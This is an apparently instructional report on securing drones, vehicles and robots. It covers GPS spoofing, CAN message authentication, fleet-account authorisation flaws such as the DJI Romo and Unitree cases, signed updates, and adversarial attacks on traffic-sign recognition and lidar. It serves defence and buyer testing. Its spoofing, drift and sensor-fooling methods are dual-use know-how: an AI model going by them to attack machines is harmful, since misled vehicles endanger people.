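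With signing on, the ground station adds 13 bytes to each message: one for the link number, six for a timestamp and six for an authentication tag. To compute the tag, it runs a standard hash function over a secret key, the message, the link number and the timestamp, then keeps the first six bytes of the result. The drone does the same calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. It also rejects any message with a timestamp earlier than the previous one on the same stream, or more than a minute behind the drone's own clock.

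A random guess at a 48-bit tag has about a 1 in 281 trillion chance of succeeding. At a thousand tries a second, an attacker would need nearly 9,000 years on average to succeed. Stealing the key is far easier, so each drone should have its own key. If a whole fleet shares one, anyone who recovers a crashed drone may be able to command the others.

Signing doesn't hide messages, so an eavesdropper can still follow the drone's reported position unless the link is also encrypted. The owner should load the key over a cable, because anyone listening could copy a key sent by radio. Drone software may also accept some unsigned messages, such as those from an older accessory. To check for this, a technician can remove the propellers, send a harmless unsigned request from a second ground station, and confirm that the drone ignores it. The technician should then replay a recorded signed message to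 test the time check.

### When the link is lost

An authentication tag cannot get a message through a jammed channel, so the aircraft needs a plan for losing contact. Because an attacker can choose when to jam the channel, the plan has to be safe at every point on the route.

A drone that loses its radio link usually waits a few seconds for it to recover, then hovers, lands, returns to its launch point or continues its planned flight. Hovering is reasonable for a short gap, but it drains the battery. Landing immediately is safe over an empty field but dangerous over a motorway. Returning to the launch point works in many places, but it usually depends on satellite positioning, which the attacker may also be jamming. A better plan for a delivery drone might be to hover for ten seconds, then fly to the nearest of several preselected landing sites. If it no longer has a trustworthy position,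 it could descend slowly where it is.

A drone that loses its authenticated link must not accept commands over an unauthenticated backup, because an attacker could jam the first link and send commands on the second. The drone's stored launch location also needs protection. If a false satellite signal changes it before take-off, the drone will fly to the wrong place when it tries to return home.

An owner can test this by switching off the ground station during a flight over open ground, with a safety pilot ready to take over by a separate link. The test should also include a flight with both the ground station and the satellite receiver off, because simple return-home plans handle that combination worst.

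### Jamming and spoofing satellite signals

A satellite receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals. Each satellite broadcasts its orbit and the exact time of transmission. The receiver multiplies the travel time by the speed of light, which gives a distance, but its own cheap clock adds the same error to every measurement. For satellite i, the measured distance is

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

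where x is the receiver's position, sᵢ the satellite's position, c the speed of light and b the clock error. The position has three coordinates, so there are four unknowns in all, and the receiver needs at least four satellites.

Satellite positioning signals reach the receiver fainter than its background noise, so a weak transmitter can jam them. Jamming usually leaves the machine with no position, a fault it can detect. A spoofer sends imitation signals with slightly different timing or contents, and the receiver calculates a false position that looks normal. A timing error of a tenth of a microsecond changes a measured distance by 30 metres.

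*Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2012 test in the New Mexico desert. False GPS signals made a hovering helicopter drone calculate that it was rising, so it dived to compensate, and a safety pilot had to rescue it. The team were university specialists who had built their own spoofer. Since then, others have published software that generates imitation satellite signals, so an owner shouldn't rely on an attack feasibility rating that assumes the attacker is an expert.

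Receivers can detect crude spoofing by checking for a sudden rise in signal strength or a jump in their own clock error. A receiver with several antennas can also measure where signals come from, which helps because a single spoofer sends all its signals from one direction, while real satellites are spread across the sky.

### Authenticated satellite signals

OSNMA, the authentication service of Europe's Galileo satellites, became operational in July 2025 and is open to anyone with a suitable receiver. The system publishes each key after it has finished using it. One shared secret key wouldn't work, because every receiver would need a copy and any owner could extract it.

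The satellite sends its navigation data with a tag, and about 30 seconds later sends the key used to make the tag. The receiver stores the data until the key arrives, then checks the tag. The operators made all the keys in a chain by applying a one-way function F, so that F(Kᵢ) = Kᵢ₋₁. The receiver verifies a new key by checking that repeated applications of F lead back to a starting key that the operators have digitally signed. Nobody can reverse F to predict the next key.

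Once a key is public, anyone can use it to forge tags. The receiver must therefore reject any tag that arrives after its key was due for release, which requires a clock accurate to within about 30 seconds. The receiver can't set that clock from the same unverified satellite signals, because a spoofer could turn it back and forge tags with keys that are already public.

The waiting also delays the first trustworthy position. *Improving Galileo OSNMA Time To First Authenticated Fix* (Galan, Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues, 2024) measured this delay with recorded signals, for receivers that already held the necessary starting data. With improved software, the delay averaged 68.8 seconds under an open sky and 146.1 seconds in dense city streets, down from 266.1 seconds in those streets without the improvements. A drone flying at 15 metres a second would cover about a kilometre during the open-sky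 delay and more than two during the city delay, so it should get its first authenticated position before take-off.

OSNMA's main limit is that it authenticates a message's contents but not its arrival time. An attacker can therefore rebroadcast genuine signals with a short delay, which changes the measured distances but leaves every tag valid. The service also covers only Galileo. Many receivers combine Galileo with the American GPS, whose ordinary civilian signals have no such protection, so a position marked "authenticated" should use only satellites that passed the check. Like any other authentication, OSNMA does not protect against jamming.

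### Checking a position against other estimates

A machine can catch some of what OSNMA misses by comparing each position it gets from satellites, called a fix, with its own prediction. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, which a computer can use to calculate how far the machine has moved since the last fix. The computer can also estimate this movement from how the ground shifts in a camera's view.

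Suppose the prediction and the fix each have a standard deviation of 2 metres along one direction, and their errors are independent. The variances add, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 metres. A common rule is to reject any fix that differs from the prediction by more than three standard deviations, here about 8.5 metres. The machine should therefore reject a spoofed fix 12 metres from the prediction.

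Ordinary positioning errors will sometimes exceed the limit too. If errors are normally distributed, this happens about once in 370 fixes, or every six minutes at one fix a second. Requiring two fixes in a row to exceed the limit would reduce false alarms to about one every 38 hours if each error were independent of the last. In practice, false alarms will be more frequent because a signal reflection from a building can disturb several fixes in a row.

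The check has a serious weakness against slow changes. Most navigation software corrects its prediction with every fix it accepts, so spoofed fixes can gradually pull the prediction along with them. In this example the two sources are equally reliable, so the software would move its estimate halfway towards each new fix. If the false position drifts by 1 metre a second, the difference between the prediction and each new fix settles at 2 metres, far below the limit. After a minute the estimate is 59 metres off, and the alarm has not sounded.

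The remedy is to compare satellite fixes with a position estimate that isn't corrected using them. Inertial sensors can provide such an estimate only briefly. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of half a metre after 10 seconds, but 18 metres after a minute. A camera or lidar that matches the surroundings to a stored map can provide one for longer, because its errors don't build up in this way, but it may fail over water, in darkness or after the landscape has changed. An attacker may also be able to fool the camera, but would then have to make the two false positions agree.

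Combining several sensors isn't enough if the software gives too much weight to one that is being spoofed. In *Drift with Devil* (2020), Shen, Won and colleagues tested a driverless car's positioning software, which combined satellite, inertial and lidar data, on six recordings of real drives. They found short periods when the other sources became uncertain and the software relied mostly on the satellite position. In simulation, they exploited these periods to push the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the wrong lane of traffic in at least 91.3%. The attack required a spoofer that could follow the car and control its false position precisely, which is well beyond a beginner. Even so, the map-matched position should have its own alarm, separate from the blended estimate.

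The replay test for dosing models also works here. The owner adds false offsets to recorded satellite data, so the test requires no transmission. It should cover a sudden jump, a slow drift and a false starting position. The false starting position is easy to overlook because inertial sensors and cameras that only measure movement will track every metre from the wrong place.

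## Protecting vehicles, drones and robots from takeover

An attacker can still take over a machine that has authenticated radio commands and trustworthy position data. They might start it without its key, connect to its internal wiring, or log in to the website the manufacturer uses to manage every unit it has sold. Any AI model on board keeps working normally during such an attack, so a better model would not prevent it.

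### The Kia and Hyundai thefts

Ordinary cars are the clearest example of how quickly this kind of attack can spread. An engine immobiliser stops a car from starting unless it detects the right electronic key. Modern immobilisers check a chip in the key by challenge and response. *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024), from IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, reports that immobilisers were standard on 92% of other brands' 2011 models in the United States, but only 17% of Hyundai and Kia models.

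For years, thieves took little advantage of this. Then some found a quick way to start the cars without a key, and a group of young people known as the Kia Boys spread the method in social media videos.

| Hyundai and Kia vehicles | Before | During the wave | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts in Minneapolis and Saint Paul | 384 (2021) | 3,293 (2022) | – |
| Share of all vehicles stolen in Saint Paul | 3.8% (2020) | 33.5% (2023) | 22% (2025) |
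| US theft claims per 1,000 cars insured for a year | About 1 (early 2020) | 11.7 (late 2023) | About 5 (late 2024) |
| Share of all US vehicle thefts | – | 21% (2023) | 14% (2025) |

The local figures come from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025), and the shares of national thefts from Insurance Journal (2026). The insurance claims include thefts of parts and belongings as well as whole cars. The Highway Loss Data Institute (2021), a sister organisation of IIHS, estimated that claims for the two brands in Wisconsin were more than 30 times higher in 2021 than in 2019.

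The cars had always been easy to steal, and their main protection was that few people knew how. The videos meant that thieves no longer had to discover the method themselves, work that the points method for rating attacks counts mostly as elapsed time and expertise. They also gave people a new reason to steal, because some young thieves wanted status rather than a car to sell. A rating based on who had stolen these cars in the past would have missed both changes.

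The videos may not explain the whole increase. Claims began to rise in mid-2020, during the pandemic, and the institute attributes the later surge only partly to social media. But claims across all manufacturers stayed fairly stable, so a general rise in car theft does not explain the increase well.

According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, the 2022 car thefts in Minneapolis were linked to five homicides, 13 shootings, 36 robberies and 265 road accidents.

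### What the software update achieved

In February 2023, Hyundai and Kia began offering a free software update that lets a car start only if a key is in the ignition. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) compares eligible cars with and without the update, using insurance data for 2023 and 2024. Updated cars had 46% fewer theft claims and 52% fewer claims for theft of the whole vehicle. They also had 50% more vandalism claims, probably because thieves broke in, failed to start the car and left it damaged.

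The analysis adjusts for model, state, local vehicle density and driver's age, among other things. But owners were not randomly assigned the update, and those who booked it may also have parked more carefully. Some thieves may have moved on to cars without the update, which would make the difference look larger than the real benefit. Others may have given up on both brands, which would make it look smaller. Claims did fall for both groups in 2024, and the gap between them narrowed.

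The protection is incomplete partly because the update works only if the driver locks the car with the remote control. IIHS points out that many people use the switch on the door instead. A factory-fitted immobiliser works without any action from the driver. State prosecutors also alleged that thieves could often bypass the update. Fortune (2025) describes a man whose car was stolen nine times, seven of them after the update.

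The update also had not reached every car. By December 2024, only about 40% of the eligible cars on the manufacturers' lists had it, though the share among cars still on the road was probably higher because some of the others may have been scrapped. In a December 2025 settlement with 35 attorneys general, the companies agreed to fit immobilisers to all future cars sold in the United States. They also agreed to offer owners a metal sleeve that protects the ignition, including those who already had the update. The companies estimated that the sleeves could cost more than $500 million.

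### Why internal networks accepted every message

An immobiliser protects only a car's starting system. A modern car has dozens of small computers that control the engine, brakes, steering, locks and other parts, and they exchange messages over shared wires. The most common system is the Controller Area Network (CAN), which Bosch introduced in 1986. A CAN message contains an identifier, which shows its subject and priority, followed by up to eight bytes of data and a checksum. Every computer on the network receives the message, and those that need the data use it.

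Like a Modbus request, a CAN message has no field that proves who sent it. Any device on the network can send a message giving the car's speed as 30 kilometres an hour, and the computers that use the speed will accept it. This design was reasonable when the carmaker had installed everything on the network. It kept messages short and fast, and engineers could add a part without reprogramming the others.

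Cars later gained mobile data links, Bluetooth and entertainment systems, which let outsiders reach a network designed as if they couldn't. The diagnostic port, where a mechanic plugs in a tool, is another way in, and it may have contributed to a rise in thefts of the Chevrolet Camaro. IIHS's *Camaro ZL1 tops chart of most-stolen vehicles* (2025) cites press reports that thieves were using the port to copy key codes. In March 2024, Camaros from model years 2016 to 2024 had 18.3 theft claims per 1,000 cars insured for a year, compared with about 1.3 for the 2010 to 2015 models. The difference fits the reports, because the 2016 model introduced push-button starting, but it doesn't prove them. General Motors began offering a free software update in March 2025, but only for the 2020 to 2024 models, even though the problem seems to have started with the 2016 ones.

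### Gateways and authenticated messages

Carmakers can use segmentation too, with a gateway between a car's internal networks that forwards only messages on a fixed list. For example, the entertainment system may need the car's speed to adjust the volume, but it has no reason to send a braking command, so the gateway blocks any it sends. The gateway can also check that a diagnostic tool belongs to an authorised workshop before forwarding any message that changes a setting.

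A gateway filters only messages that pass between networks, so it cannot block messages from a device that an attacker has connected to the same wires as the brakes. A permitted message can also carry false data. The gateway can reject an impossible speed, such as 900 kilometres an hour, but not a plausible false one, such as 60 when the car is doing 90.

Message authentication codes, the tags that protect radio commands, address the first of these weaknesses. A counter stops replays here too. To save space, the sender may transmit only the last few bits of the counter, while both sides keep the full number in memory. That memory has to survive a loss of power, or the counter could return to an earlier value and the receiver might accept old recordings again. Engineers can check this on a test vehicle by recording a harmless message, disconnecting and reconnecting the battery, and replaying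 the message to confirm that the receiver still rejects it.

A valid tag proves only that the sender had the key. If an attacker takes over the computer that normally sends steering commands, its false commands will have valid tags. Commands from a driving model that has misread a road sign will also have valid tags. The receiving computer therefore needs its own limits on which commands it will carry out.

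### How strong a 24-bit tag is

Tags on CAN messages have to be short because they share an ordinary message's eight bytes with the data. AUTOSAR, a partnership that writes common software standards for carmakers, defines one profile with a 24-bit tag and 8 bits of a counter, which together take up half of those eight bytes.

A 24-bit tag has 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible values, so about one forged message in 16.8 million will pass by luck. At 100 tries a second, that many tries take about 167,800 seconds, or 47 hours. An attacker might succeed sooner or later than that. The chance of at least one success after n tries is

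P = 1 − (1 − 1/2²⁴)ⁿ

which gives about 2% after one hour and 63% after 47 hours.

A lockout makes guessing much slower. If the receiver allows only ten failed messages a minute, 16.8 million tries take more than three years. But a lockout can also help an attacker who only wants to cause disruption. The receiver can't identify the sender of a bad message, so if it blocks all messages of that type, it also blocks the genuine ones. For brakes or steering, it may be better to keep checking each message, raise an alarm and bring the car to a safe stop.

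The right length for a tag also depends on how much harm a single message can do. A car's computers may report its speed many times a second, so a genuine reading would soon replace a false one. A forged command to unlock the doors has to succeed only once, which is a reason to give such commands a longer tag. Each extra bit doubles the average number of guesses an attacker needs.

An attacker who could target many cars at once would also succeed sooner. With 1,000 cars and 100 tries a second on each, the first forged message would be accepted in under three minutes on average. The attacker would have to connect a device to every car, though a flaw in the maker's online service might provide the same access remotely.

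### Fleets controlled through online accounts

Many cars, drones and robots stay connected to their maker's servers, and their owners control them through an app. When a command arrives, the server has to check who sent it (authentication) and whether that person is allowed to control that machine (authorisation). If the server skips the second check, any customer who logs in may be able to control other people's machines.

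In early 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to use a video game controller to steer a new DJI Romo, a robot vacuum cleaner with cameras and a microphone. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* describes how Azdoufal built an app that used the robot's own credentials to connect to DJI's servers. The servers treated Azdoufal as the owner of nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries, with access to live video, sound and maps of people's homes. DroneXL (2026) notes that the encryption worked properly and the permissions were at fault.

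Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how his robot vacuum communicated with the servers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, takes this as a sign that such tools let people with less technical knowledge find and exploit flaws, but the case is limited evidence for that because Azdoufal writes software for a living. The assistant was helping with a harmless project on his own device, and the servers then mistakenly gave him access to other people's vacuums. A safeguard in the assistant that blocked requests to attack other people's machines would not have prevented this, because he made no such request.

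DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says that DJI found the problem in late January, before two researchers reported it, and has no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. DJI released fixes on 8 and 10 February, which installed automatically. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* reports that some other weaknesses remained at that point, including a way to view video without the security PIN. DJI later said it had fully resolved the issue.

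Central control makes repairs faster. A single mistake exposed thousands of machines, but DJI could fix them all within days, while Hyundai and Kia had reached fewer than half of the listed cars after almost two years.

Carmakers have made similar mistakes in websites meant for their own staff and dealers. In *Hacking Subaru*, the security researcher Sam Curry describes testing Subaru's customer app in November 2024, then finding a serious weakness in an employee portal. According to SecurityWeek, anyone with access to the portal could add themselves as an authorised user of a customer's car, then lock, unlock, start or stop it remotely. The owner received no notification. Subaru fixed the flaw within 24 hours of Curry's report.

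Another researcher, Eaton Zveare, found a way to create a national administrator's account on a different carmaker's dealer portal. With a friend's permission, Zveare transferred the friend's car to a new account, then located it, unlocked it and started its engine, SecurityWeek reported in August 2025. Mexico Business News' *API Flaws in Automaker Portal Expose Data, Enable Car Control* explains that the portal relied on security checks that ran in the user's browser, where the user could change them. The carmaker, which Zveare did not name, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before.

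### Authorising each machine separately

These cases have the same remedy. For every request, the server should check whether this account is allowed to send this command to this machine, and refuse if it finds no record of that permission. The check has to cover requests for video and location data as well as movement commands. It should also apply to staff, since a customer service agent may need to see whether a car is online but rarely needs to start its engine.

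The service can limit the damage if the check fails somewhere. It can notify the owner whenever someone adds a user, and require a person to press a button on the machine before a new account takes control. It can also limit how many machines one account may command in an hour. A limit of ten would not inconvenience a household with two vacuums, but would prevent its account from commanding 7,000. A fleet operator needs a higher limit, perhaps with a second employee's approval for any command that goes to every vehicle.

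Permissions also have to end when ownership ends. If a company sells a used delivery robot and the company's old account still works, its former employees could drive the robot around the buyer's premises.

### Unique keys

A machine can also expose the rest of its fleet if every unit contains the same secret. In September 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth feature that owners use to connect four-legged and humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree to Wi-Fi. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, report that all units used the same encryption keys to protect this feature, so someone who extracted the keys from one robot could use them against any other. They also call the security design of Unitree's G1 humanoid "the most mature we have observed in commercial robotics", but the shared keys let an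 attacker within Bluetooth range get past much of it and take full control.

IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* adds that, according to the researchers, an infected robot could automatically attack others nearby. This is close to what Brundage and colleagues feared in 2018, that identical robots would all fail in the same way. The remedy, as with drones and radio handsets, is to give each robot its own key.

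Unique keys don't protect robots if the maker's server gives them to the wrong people. In 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme found that Unitree's servers would give anyone with a free account the key to any nearby G1, because they did not check who owned the robot. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes how Laflamme combined this flaw with others to take over a G1, then used it to attack a second one. Laflamme tested only two robots in one room, so it is unclear how far such an attack would spread in a warehouse. The G1 weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms), and Laflamme warns that an attacker could switch off its collision detection.

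Unitree added the missing ownership check by early August. However, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported on 28 August that the robot's own software still had weaknesses and that no published guidance confirmed which version would fix them. Finding these flaws took Laflamme about three months and was not low-skill work, but later attackers can start from the published work, as with the Kia thefts.

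### Signed updates

Makers need to be able to correct mistakes like these remotely, but an attacker who can install a false update gains control of everything the software does. To prevent this, the maker digitally signs each update with a private key that never leaves its premises, and the machine checks the signature with the matching public key. Someone who takes the machine apart can read the public key but can't use it to sign updates.

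Encryption alone does not secure a robot's updates. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's vulnerability database, explains that Unitree encrypted its updates with key material that an attacker could obtain. The attacker could then alter an update, and the robot might still accept it. As of February 2026, the flaw appeared to affect all of Unitree's products, but nobody had published a way to get a malicious update onto a robot.

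The signature should also cover the version number, and the machine should refuse to install anything older than what it already has. Otherwise, an attacker could install an old version with a valid signature and exploit a flaw the maker has since fixed. Signing can't help if an attacker steals the private key or slips harmful code into an update before the maker signs it. A maker with a large fleet can limit the damage by sending each update to a small group of machines first.

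### Disclosure programmes

Outsiders found most of the flaws described here, so it matters how a company treats people who report them. Through a disclosure programme, a company tells researchers where to report a flaw, what testing it allows and when to expect a reply. Some companies also pay rewards, known as bug bounties.

Unitree's handling of vulnerability reports has improved. Makris and Finisterre contacted the company in May 2025, but it stopped replying in July, and they published their findings in September with no fix in place. Nine days later, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes. Makris also said that Nottinghamshire Police in England, which was testing one of the affected robots, had ignored a private warning. Unitree handled Laflamme's report in 2026 much better, paying $5,000 and checking the fixes with Laflamme, who called the cooperation close to ideal.

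A long-running bug bounty programme does not guarantee a secure product. DJI started its programme in 2017, and DJI's *[DBBP25-02] April to July 2025 Bounties Announcement* (2025) lists 16 flaws that the company resolved in four months after reports from 10 researchers. Yet the vacuum flaw came to light in 2026. Publishing such figures is still a good sign, because a maker of complex robots that has never announced a flaw may not be looking for flaws, or may not be telling its customers about them.

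### How a buyer can check

Security varies widely between products that look similar. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) finds large differences among six four-legged robot platforms, which arise partly because some makers design for company fleets and others for hobbyists. It describes Boston Dynamics' Spot as a widely accepted benchmark for security. A buyer can ask for evidence of security before signing a contract, then test one or two units before ordering the rest.

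| Defence | Evidence to request | Test on the buyer's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Immobiliser | Confirmation that it is fitted to this exact model and switches on by itself | Try to start the vehicle with a mechanical copy of the key that has no chip |
| Authenticated internal messages | A list of the commands that carry tags, with tag lengths and lockout rules | Have a laboratory replay a harmless recorded message |
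| Per-device authorisation | An independent test of the customer app and the staff and dealer portals | Register two machines to separate accounts and confirm that neither account can see or command the other's machine |
| Unique keys | A written statement that units share no secret keys | Have a laboratory compare two units |
| Signed updates | A description of how the machine checks signatures and version numbers | Offer a spare unit an altered update, then an old one, and confirm that it refuses both |
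| Disclosure programme | A public contact address and dated notices of past fixes | Send the security team a question and time the reply |

In the two-account test, the tester has to send requests directly to the server, with the maker's permission, because the app may hide other people's machines while the server still answers requests about them. The maker should also allow the laboratory tests in writing.

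Certificates are useful but can't replace these tests. DJI lists three for the Romo, including one for ETSI EN 303 645, a European security standard for connected consumer products. The company does not say whether it obtained them before or after its servers gave one customer access to thousands of homes. A buyer should ask when the test was done and whether it covered the online service or only the device. The contract should also state how long the maker will supply security updates, which product-security law increasingly requires.

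Some owners already have a machine that fails these checks. In IEEE Spectrum, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches advised owners of Unitree robots to turn off Bluetooth and connect the robot to a Wi-Fi network with no other devices on it. The separate network keeps a compromised robot away from the owner's other computers, but it does not stop commands that arrive through the maker's servers. If the robot can work without those servers, the owner can block its internet access and allow it only for updates.

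## Testing cameras and other sensors against altered signs and objects

A car with authenticated messages and signed updates can still misread an altered road sign, because it cannot authenticate the light reaching its camera. An attacker who alters a sign needs no password or connection to the car. Researchers have fooled recognition models this way many times. Far fewer have tested complete vehicles, and those tests have given very different results.

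### Why a small change can mislead a model

A recognition model turns an image into a set of scores, one for each kind of object it knows, and reports the kind with the highest score. Training adjusts the model until its scores are right for a large set of example pictures, but doesn't force it to use the same clues as a person. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared people with a model by removing features of a stop sign one at a time. People relied most on the word on the sign, while the model relied more on shape and colour. A model can therefore classify an object as a sign when a driver would not.

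Many tiny changes can also add up. Suppose a simple model multiplies the brightness of each pixel, xᵢ, by a weight, wᵢ, and adds the results to get a score. If someone changes every pixel by a small amount δ in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by

δ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 10,000 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and a change of 0.01, each pixel contributes 0.001, but the total is 10. Real models are more complicated, and *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu et al., 2025) notes that there is still no widely accepted explanation of why such changes work. Engineers therefore can't fix the problem by removing a known cause.

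Changes to a real object have to be larger than changes to an image file, because they must still work despite printing and differences in distance, viewing angle and light. Attackers rarely have a copy of the car's own model, so they usually design the change on a publicly available model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it fools the car's model too.

In a hiding attack, someone alters a real object so that the system fails to report it. In an appearing attack, someone presents an object that makes the system report a sign or obstacle that isn't there. (A written sign that a robot reads correctly and then obeys is a separate problem.)

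Studies in 2017 and 2018 showed that stickers on a stop sign could mislead research models. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) tested altered speed signs on a production car. They generated about 1,500 candidates, tested them on a television and printed only the most promising. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap. The 40% figure is a poor estimate of how often an untested sign would work, because the team had already discarded most of the candidates. It also includes cases in which the car's sign reader froze for about a minute.

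### Hiding signs from four production cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, reports the broadest test on commercial vehicles. The team borrowed or rented four recent models from leading brands in the United States and tried to stop them from detecting stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. One car could read both types of sign and the others only one each, which gave five pairings of car and sign. The team tested two versions of each of three published attack methods on every pairing, for a total of 30 combinations.

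Of these combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two worked on every run, and both hid a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which mostly measured transfer between research models. A method's published rate was also a poor predictor of its effect on a car. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, never worked, while one with a rate of 18.9% worked every time in one combination.

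The team had to rebuild all three methods because nobody had published the code. On research models, the rebuilt versions performed about as well as the originals or better, so poor copies are unlikely to explain the failures. But the team ran each combination only three times, and an attack that works 30% of the time would fail all three runs about a third of the time.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands. The team tested one model from each of four brands, and a brand may use different systems in different models.

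### How a car remembers a sign

Many cars keep a sign in memory after the camera stops detecting it. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, took it away for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four car models kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, which the researchers call spatial memorization. Ordinary tracking software usually keeps an object in memory for less than three seconds after it was last detected.

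This memory makes sense for road signs because a speed limit still applies after the camera can no longer see the sign, and a lorry may briefly block the view of a stop sign.

It also makes hiding harder and appearing easier. To hide a sign, the attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect and store it. If it works with probability p at each of n moments, and the moments are independent, it hides the sign with probability

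P(hide) = pⁿ

An appearing attack has to work only once. If it works with probability q at each moment, then

P(appear) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose a sign is in view for two seconds and the car needs a tenth of a second to store it, which gives 20 intervals. A hiding attack with a 90% chance of working in each interval has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of working in all 20. An appearing attack with a 5% chance of working in each interval has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of working at least once.

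Wang and colleagues found a similar reversal when they applied formulas like these to measurements of a method that can either hide objects or make them appear. When transferred to unfamiliar research models, its hiding version worked in 38.9% of frames on average. With memory taken into account, the estimated success rate was 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for appearing. A test that reports only the average over all frames can therefore misidentify the more dangerous attack.

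### When the moments are not independent

Successive camera frames show the same sign in nearly the same light from nearly the same angle. If an attack works in one frame, it will probably work in the next. The car therefore has fewer separate chances to detect a hidden sign, and an appearing attack has fewer separate chances to work.

| How the 20 moments behave | Hiding attack, 90% at each moment | Appearing attack, 5% at each moment |
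|---|---|---|
| All independent | 12% | 64% |
| Four independent groups of five | 66% | 19% |
| All succeed or fail together | 90% | 5% |

Repeated runs on the production cars seem strongly correlated, because every combination either worked on all three runs or failed on all three. The figures that assume independent runs are therefore best treated as one end of a range.

The car's speed also affects how often a hiding attack succeeds. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 miles an hour, the limit at their rooftop test site, starting about 50 metres from the sign. If a car takes one second to store a sign, it gets about 22 chances to do so at 5 miles an hour but only about four at 30. If those chances are independent, an attack that works 90% of the time at each one would hide the sign for the whole approach about 10% of the time at the lower speed and 66% at the higher. The slow test may therefore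 have made the cars look safer than they would be on a road.

Memory is probably only part of the reason so many attacks failed. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks the researchers tried on it, and the car that missed the stop signs had memory.

A late detection can also be dangerous, even though it counts as a failed attack. In a test on a model whose design the researchers knew, one method hid a stop sign in nearly every frame at 20 to 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. When they accounted for the car remembering signs it had already detected, they put the method's overall success rate at 6.6%, because the car would almost certainly detect the sign before passing it. But a car at 30 miles an hour needs about 13 metres to stop under firm braking, plus the distance it covers before the brakes respond. If it first detects the sign at 15 metres, it may display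 the sign correctly and still fail to stop in time.

### A 97% success rate for appearing attacks

Ma and colleagues tested appearing attacks on production vehicles from two leading brands. They drove each vehicle past the test object ten times in each scenario, with the object either directly ahead or to one side. An observer in the back seat watched whether the car displayed a speed limit of 5 km/h or a warning about children crossing. After each run, the team moved the car away and made sure the sign was no longer in its memory, so one success could not carry over to the next. The overall success rate was 97%.

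This result is consistent with the low rate for hiding attacks, because the car's memory helps an appearing attack. But memory may not have been necessary. In separate outdoor tests on a research model, the speed limit attack worked in 97.7% of frames on sunny days and 96.6% at night. The attack method was also newer than those in the hiding study, so comparing the two studies' success rates does not isolate the effect of memory. The studies share two authors and measure success similarly, so they are easier to compare, but neither is a fully independent check on the other.

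The production cars displayed the wrong sign, but the test did not measure whether they would have braked. In a simulator, Ma and colleagues found that a false stop sign made a self-driving system stop in all ten attempts. Two older kinds of attack never made it stop, mainly because the system recognised their objects too late to react. A driver who sees a false speed limit on the dashboard can ignore it, but a car that brakes for it on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision.

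Designing such an object takes expertise in machine learning. Once someone publishes a working design, other attackers may only need to print it, so the feasibility rating can change as abruptly as it did for the delivery robot. However, a design may not work on other cars, and a manufacturer can change its model in an update.

### Laser scanners

Lidar doesn't recognise printed patterns, but it can be attacked with a laser. It sends out laser pulses and times the echoes, and a stronger pulse from another laser can overwrite the real echo. An attacker can use this to add false points to the car's picture of its surroundings or remove real ones. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports that the strongest removal attack can erase almost every point across an 80-degree field of view. Attackers can also target positioning software that matches lidar readings to a map.

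Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested this at road speeds in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. They aimed the attack from the roadside at a lidar on the roof of an approaching car, starting when it was about 110 metres away. At 60 km/h, the attack hid a pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is roughly its braking distance, excluding reaction time. Without the attack, the detection software always found the pedestrian at 20 to 30 metres.

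The lidar data did not control the car in that test, so the team ran slower tests with a vehicle driven by open-source self-driving software. The vehicle hit an inflatable mock car at 5 km/h after the attack hid the mock car from the lidar. In another test, the vehicle was travelling at 15 km/h and stopped for a wall that did not exist. The false wall depended on the predictable scanning pattern of the vehicle's older lidar.

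Manufacturers added two features to newer lidars to stop them from interfering with each other, and both also hinder attackers. Timing randomisation varies when the pulses go out, so an attacker can't predict when to send a false echo. Pulse fingerprinting gives the pulses a pattern that the receiver checks when they return.

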